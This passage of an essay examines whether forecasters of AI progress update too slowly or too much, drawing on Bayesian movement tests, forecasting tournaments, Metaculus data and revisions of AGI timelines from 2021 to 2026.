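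Carlsmith worried about people who become much more afraid of AI each time they try a better model, even though they expected the model to be better. He imagined someone who was 80% sure that GPT-6, then years away, would be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if GPT-6 was scary smart and 10% if it wasn't. Their probability should already be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, so saying 10% now while expecting to be frightened later is inconsistent. Carlsmith thought he had made a similar mistake. He had once given a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. These implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems were built, and he expected to be more frightened than that when he saw them.

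Some people can still reasonably expect their worry to rise for a while. Carlsmith credited Katja Grace with the example of a passenger in a boat on a river who is 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance of seeing no sign, which would raise the risk to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing the sign, which would lower it to zero. The risk therefore rises by a factor of 1.25 with probability 1/1.25, which is exactly at the limit. Someone who thinks AGI is likely and catastrophe unlikely may be in the same position, if evidence that AGI is coming arrives before evidence about whether it is safe. But a passenger who sees no sign and raises their estimate of the risk to 50% has either learned something surprising or got the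 first estimate wrong.

The limit is fairly loose when applied to Metaculus. A median of 2035 means a 50% chance of AGI by then. If forecasters with a median of 2052 had given AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, they could, without inconsistency, have put the chance of someday raising that to 50% as high as 40%.

### Adding up the movement

Carlsmith's limit identifies forecasters who make one implausibly large upward move. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that can also use many small moves in either direction. The test compares the sum of the squared changes in a probability p with the fall in p(1 − p). Augenblick and colleagues later applied it to sports bets and stock options.

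The two are equal on average because of the martingale property. Let p be the forecast now and q the next one. A little algebra gives:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. For a Bayesian, q equals p on average, so the right side averages zero at every step, whatever the evidence. In the simple cases Augenblick and Rabin analyzed, under-updating produced too little movement, while over-updating and strong base-rate neglect produced too much.

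Consider a forecast that goes 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1. Its movement is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.09, and its uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0. That looks like far too little movement, and therefore like someone who should have gone to 1 sooner. But suppose a Bayesian starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability. From 0.7 the forecast either rises to 0.9 or collapses to 0, and from 0.9 it goes to 1 or 0. Forecasts that start by falling mirror these. The martingale property then determines how often each path occurs:

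| Path (or its mirror image) | Frequency | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0 | 22% | 0.53 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0 | 8% | 0.89 |

The average movement is 0.25, as it should be, yet this perfect forecaster appears to update too slowly on 70% of questions. Augenblick and Rabin proved that no single series, however little it moves, can establish under-updating. A single series can still reveal over-updating, because a Bayesian who starts at 50% and ends in certainty has less than a 5% chance of producing movement above about 2.07. Six swings between 20% and 80% would exceed that.

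The history of one AGI question therefore can't prove Yudkowsky's charge. Applying the test to a series of expected dates also requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was at each point. Augenblick and Rabin showed that, without this information, any such series could be very probable for some Bayesian.

### What forecasting tournaments found

Augenblick and Rabin ran the test on a tournament in which 3,408 volunteers forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%, the opposite of what sluggish updating would produce. About 64% of the forecasters moved too much, and those who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. Random error in people's answers also adds movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculated that the error would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole excess.

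Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) did cite Edwards in *Small steps to accuracy*, a study of 515 forecasters from the same tournament. The most accurate people updated often and in small steps. Forecasters above the median in update frequency and below it in step size averaged a Brier score of 0.292, against 0.432 for those who made large, infrequent changes. The superforecasters, whom the organizers picked from the top 2% each season, made about five forecasts per question and typically moved 11 points at a time, compared with two forecasts and 20 points for the main sample.

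Small steps mostly indicated that a person's first forecast had been good and needed little correction, so they don't show that caution helps. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with updates 30% smaller, final scores got worse by up to 4%. Making the updates 20 to 30% larger improved the scores by only 0.3%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones. Atanasov and colleagues concluded that under-reaction was a very small threat to accuracy but a bigger one than over-reaction, as Edwards would have expected.

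Their own movement test seems to contradict this, since it found too much movement on average and close to the right amount only among people who took small steps. Both results can be true because enlarging every update by the same percentage changes the last forecast only in proportion to its net distance from the first. Swings up and down cancel out in that calculation, but the movement test counts every swing. Forecasters can therefore react too much to each piece of news and still finish too close to where they began. Deadlines may explain part of the shortfall, because in 73% of the questions that Atanasov and colleagues could classify, timing mattered and the event didn't happen. The right forecast on such questions falls as the deadline approaches, so people who revise only once tend to finish too high.

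### Tests on Metaculus itself

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* reports a direct test for slow updating on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If the community updated slowly, a rise in its forecast one day should make another rise more likely the next. On most questions a rise made another less likely, probably because a few noisy forecasts moved the median temporarily. The questions with the most forecasts showed slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next, but it vanished after two days.

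This is good evidence against an easily exploitable daily trend, but Yudkowsky was complaining about drift over years. Testing for correlation between successive changes is also a weak way to detect under-updating. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who gave evidence 85% of its proper weight. With 100 series of forecasts, the movement test detected the error 63% of the time and the one-step correlation test 14% of the time.

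*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* applied the movement test to 5,335 Metaculus questions, using data from March 2023 and only the second half of each question's life. Average movement was about 25% greater than the fall in uncertainty. On the 199 questions about AI it was about 50% greater, which points toward over-updating, but neither difference was statistically significant. The analysis tested each question separately and averaged the results, which could easily miss a small error common to all of them. It also mixed probabilities with forecasts of quantities, for which the test has no fixed benchmark. Only 50 of the AI questions had resolved.

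## AI forecasts compared with outcomes and later revisions, 2021 to December 2026

AI has recently advanced faster than most forecasters expected, but this does not by itself show that they update too slowly. Under-updating means revising a forecast less than the evidence warrants, and a person can do that without forecasting too low, or forecast too low without doing that. In Edwards's example of a misleading draw from the mostly red bag, the person who barely updated ended up closer to the truth than the one who followed the evidence.

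### Telling the two errors apart

Economists have a test for errors of revision, which comes from Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*. It requires two successive forecasts of the same quantity and then the outcome. The revision is the new forecast minus the old one, and the error is the outcome minus the new forecast. With many such cases, an economist can fit the line:

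error = a + b × revision

If b is positive, outcomes tend to be higher than the forecasts people have raised, which means people moved too little, and if b is negative, they moved too much. A constant error affects only a, so someone whose forecasts are always 10 points too low but who moves them by the right amount has an a of 10 and a b of 0.

For example, suppose a is 0 and, when forecasters raise their prediction of a test score from 20% to 30%, the score turns out to be 35% on average. The error is 5 points and the revision is 10, so b is 0.5. The forecasters made only two-thirds of the 15-point revision they should have made.

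Economists can get different results when they test individual forecasters than when they test the average forecast. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, examined 22 series of professional forecasts of growth, inflation, interest rates and similar quantities. Individuals mostly over-reacted to news, while the average forecast mostly under-reacted. They argue that each forecaster over-reacts to their own information but can't react to what only the others know, so the average moves less than everyone's combined information warrants. Fuhrer, however, found that individuals significantly under-react in some of the same data. Either way, a slow-moving average of AI forecasts, such as a Metaculus median, doesn't show that the individual forecasters update slowly.

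The test also requires many separate outcomes. Forecasts of interest rates were too high for much of the period that Bordalo and colleagues studied, probably because rates kept falling and forecasters adjusted only partially to the trend. AI forecasters have also faced one long trend, and most published scores compare a single forecast with a single outcome, which measures only how far the forecast was too high or too low.

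### How AI forecasts have scored

Metaculus had a mixed early record on AI. By July 2021, 41 yes-or-no questions about AI developments had resolved. The community's forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. On 16 questions about quantities, progress was faster than forecast in eight and slower in eight. In a later tournament commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

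Forecasters made larger errors in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included 169 superforecasters and subject experts. On four AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, and both had overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture.

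The four AI outcomes favor the experts' view of AI, but by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities. Multiplying them assumes the outcomes were independent, and all four depended on how quickly language models improved.

Forecasts for 2025 were better. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of that year, and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, helped analyze their answers. Half of the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the public.

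| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

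The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Some participants hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey supplied an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew about 4.8 times, so their forecasts would have been too low even with the correct starting figure. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the survey than those who expected them later.

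Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

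Other forecasters made similar errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like those of the Millennium Prize was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI agents to one such problem (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

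### When a forecast sits between two trends

Todd's explanation for the low forecasts comes closer to a claim about updating. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the older trend and the faster one, and the faster one continued.

A hypothetical example shows when a forecast halfway between two trends is a failure to update enough. Suppose the old trend implies a benchmark score of 30% and a faster trend implies 90%. Someone who considers the two equally likely should expect 60%. Then four independent results arrive, each twice as likely under the faster trend as under the old one. The odds in favor of the faster trend become 2^4, or 16:1, so its probability is 94% and the expected score is about 86%. Someone with an evidence weight c of 0.4 gets odds of only 16^0.4, or about 3:1,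 and so gives the faster trend a probability of 75% and expects a score of 75%.

If the results are not independent, the correct probability is lower. If one new model produced all four scores, they might be worth only two independent results, which would make the odds 4:1 and the probability 80%. Someone at 75% would then be nearly right. Todd's halfway forecasts updated too little only if there was already enough evidence for the faster trend, and Todd thought it was still unclear in early 2025. Todd also admits to a clearer mistake, failing to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

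### A panel that answered twice

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) measured revisions directly by asking the same panelists the same question in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The question was how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

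| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters, whose earlier AI forecasts had been lower than the experts', revised them about twice as much as the experts did. By then they no longer seemed to expect slower progress than the experts on other questions either. Their median year for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. A group's forecasts can therefore be far off even if another group is more reluctant to revise.

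It is unknown whether +0.20 or +0.39 was enough, because nobody can say how strong the evidence from those nine months was, and the outcome won't be known until 2040. Some participants changed their forecasts much more than the averages suggest, with about 15% rising by more than a full level and 11% falling by more than one. The panel's median dates for AGI, if it comes this century, were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The first survey didn't ask for dates, so these don't measure a revision.

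### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), published on LessWrong, tracks individuals who had given at least two forecasts of when AGI would arrive. During 2025 most of them moved their dates later, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Todd chose an earlier date. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their forecast moved it earlier.

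The chart is rough because its author combined different definitions of AGI, sometimes from the same person, and rounded the forecasts to four dates. The sample also isn't typical. FutureSearch (2026) noted alongside its own version of the chart that most famous people in AI never give specific predictions or don't revise them.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo's median for that takeoff had moved back to 2028 before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, but Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the single most likely year.

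The group's next forecasts are mostly about a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
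| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave two main reasons for the April change. One was new data from METR, which measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. The other was that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, who cut the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. On a simple exponential trend with a 4-month doubling time, that cut alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. Opus 4.6 also contributed to METR's data, so it affected the forecast twice. That is sound if using the model revealed something METR's measurement had missed, but otherwise it counts the same evidence twice.

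In August the group added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from Kokotajlo's estimate that programmers now work at 2 times normal speed and assume that an Automated Coder would raise this to 20 times. The excess over normal speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 5 months, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would move the date to late 2027. Kokotajlo chose the longer doubling time partly out of respect for other researchers' opinions. It is reasonable to give less weight to a few surveys in which employees judge their own productivity, though the choice could also look like conservatism.

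The August dates aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, whereas previously the forecasters hadn't agreed on what they were assuming.

The group also compared events with the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centers, while the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. An *AI 2027* co-author replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

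### The November revisions

In its November update, the group turned to a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches it when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected it in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

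The main cause was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

In one method, Lifland and colleagues kept only their model's simulated futures that contained a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. In those, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This method applies Bayes' rule directly, but it treats the estimate as certain, although METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose such a report is six times as probable if the speed-up is real as if it is not. Someone who had given the speed-up a 4% chance should then raise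 that to 20%. To reach even odds, the report would have to be 24 times as probable if the speed-up is real. Lifland and colleagues also had other evidence and used simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Whether they changed their forecasts too much depends largely on how reliable METR's report was.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also revised his forecast that month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. Largely because of AI's rapid advance in mathematics, he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion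 would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040.

Erdil isn't necessarily slower to update. As Epoch AI pointed out, people can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI late, because they think benchmarks are weak evidence of how close it is. Someone who starts with a 20% chance that AGI is near, and thinks a striking result is 1.2 times as probable if it is near as if it isn't, should move to just 23%. Someone who puts the ratio at 5 should move to 56%. Patel and Erdil could both be applying Bayes' rule correctly while disagreeing about how mathematics relates to the rest of AI research.

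### Did the forecasters overreact?

A forecast that moves later one year and earlier the next is very weak evidence that the forecaster is overreacting to each year's news. If someone's probability of AGI by a given date falls from 50% to 20% and then returns to 50%, the squared changes sum to only 0.18, far below the level of about 2 that would point to over-updating in Augenblick and Rabin's test. Finding the same reversal in ten forecasters adds little, since they were all reacting to the same releases.

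Forecasters also had a good reason to push their timelines back in 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains that unusually fast progress had seemed quite plausible that year but didn't happen. Steady progress did make the existing fast trend more trustworthy, which was a reason to raise the chance of full automation of AI research by 2033, but the piece gives more weight to the missing acceleration.

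Steady progress can rightly move people's forecasts in opposite directions. Suppose progress might be explosive, fast or slow, and the year's evidence is three times as probable if progress is fast as if it is explosive or slow. Someone who had already ruled out slow progress should then lower their forecast, while someone who had ruled out explosive progress should raise theirs.

| | Explosive | Fast | Slow |
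|---|---|---|---|
| First person, before | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| First person, after | 28% | 67% | 6% |
| Second person, before | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Second person, after | 3% | 62% | 35% |

The first person's timeline gets longer and the second's gets shorter, though both have used the same evidence correctly. If progress then accelerates, the first person should move back toward "explosive". So one would expect the reversal from sound updating on mixed evidence, though some people may still have moved too far each time.

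In *Update more slowly!*, an essay that isn't about AI, David Manheim says he thinks people update badly because they seize the first explanation that comes to mind, which can make them move too little as well as too much. In his example, a stranger claims to be psychic and correctly calls three coin flips in a row. That result is eight times as probable if the claim is true as if the stranger is guessing, but a two-headed coin would make it just as probable as psychic powers would. In the comments, Manheim explains that "slowly" means thinking for longer before updating, not giving the evidence less weight, so his advice doesn't support an evidence weight below 1.

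Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises its author's forecast that AI would handle software tasks about 4 times as long as those in METR's tests when the results were easy and cheap to check. The real figure seemed to be around 20 times, and possibly well over 100. This fits much faster progress on work a computer can check at least as well as it fits fast progress everywhere. Someone who had considered only whether AI was improving quickly or slowly would miss the first explanation.

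Manheim recommended waiting mainly to people who don't need to decide yet. Lifland and colleagues thought AI companies already needed to. They published their November forecast quickly, warning that the modeling might contain errors, because they wanted the companies to pause or slow down before the forecast period ended.
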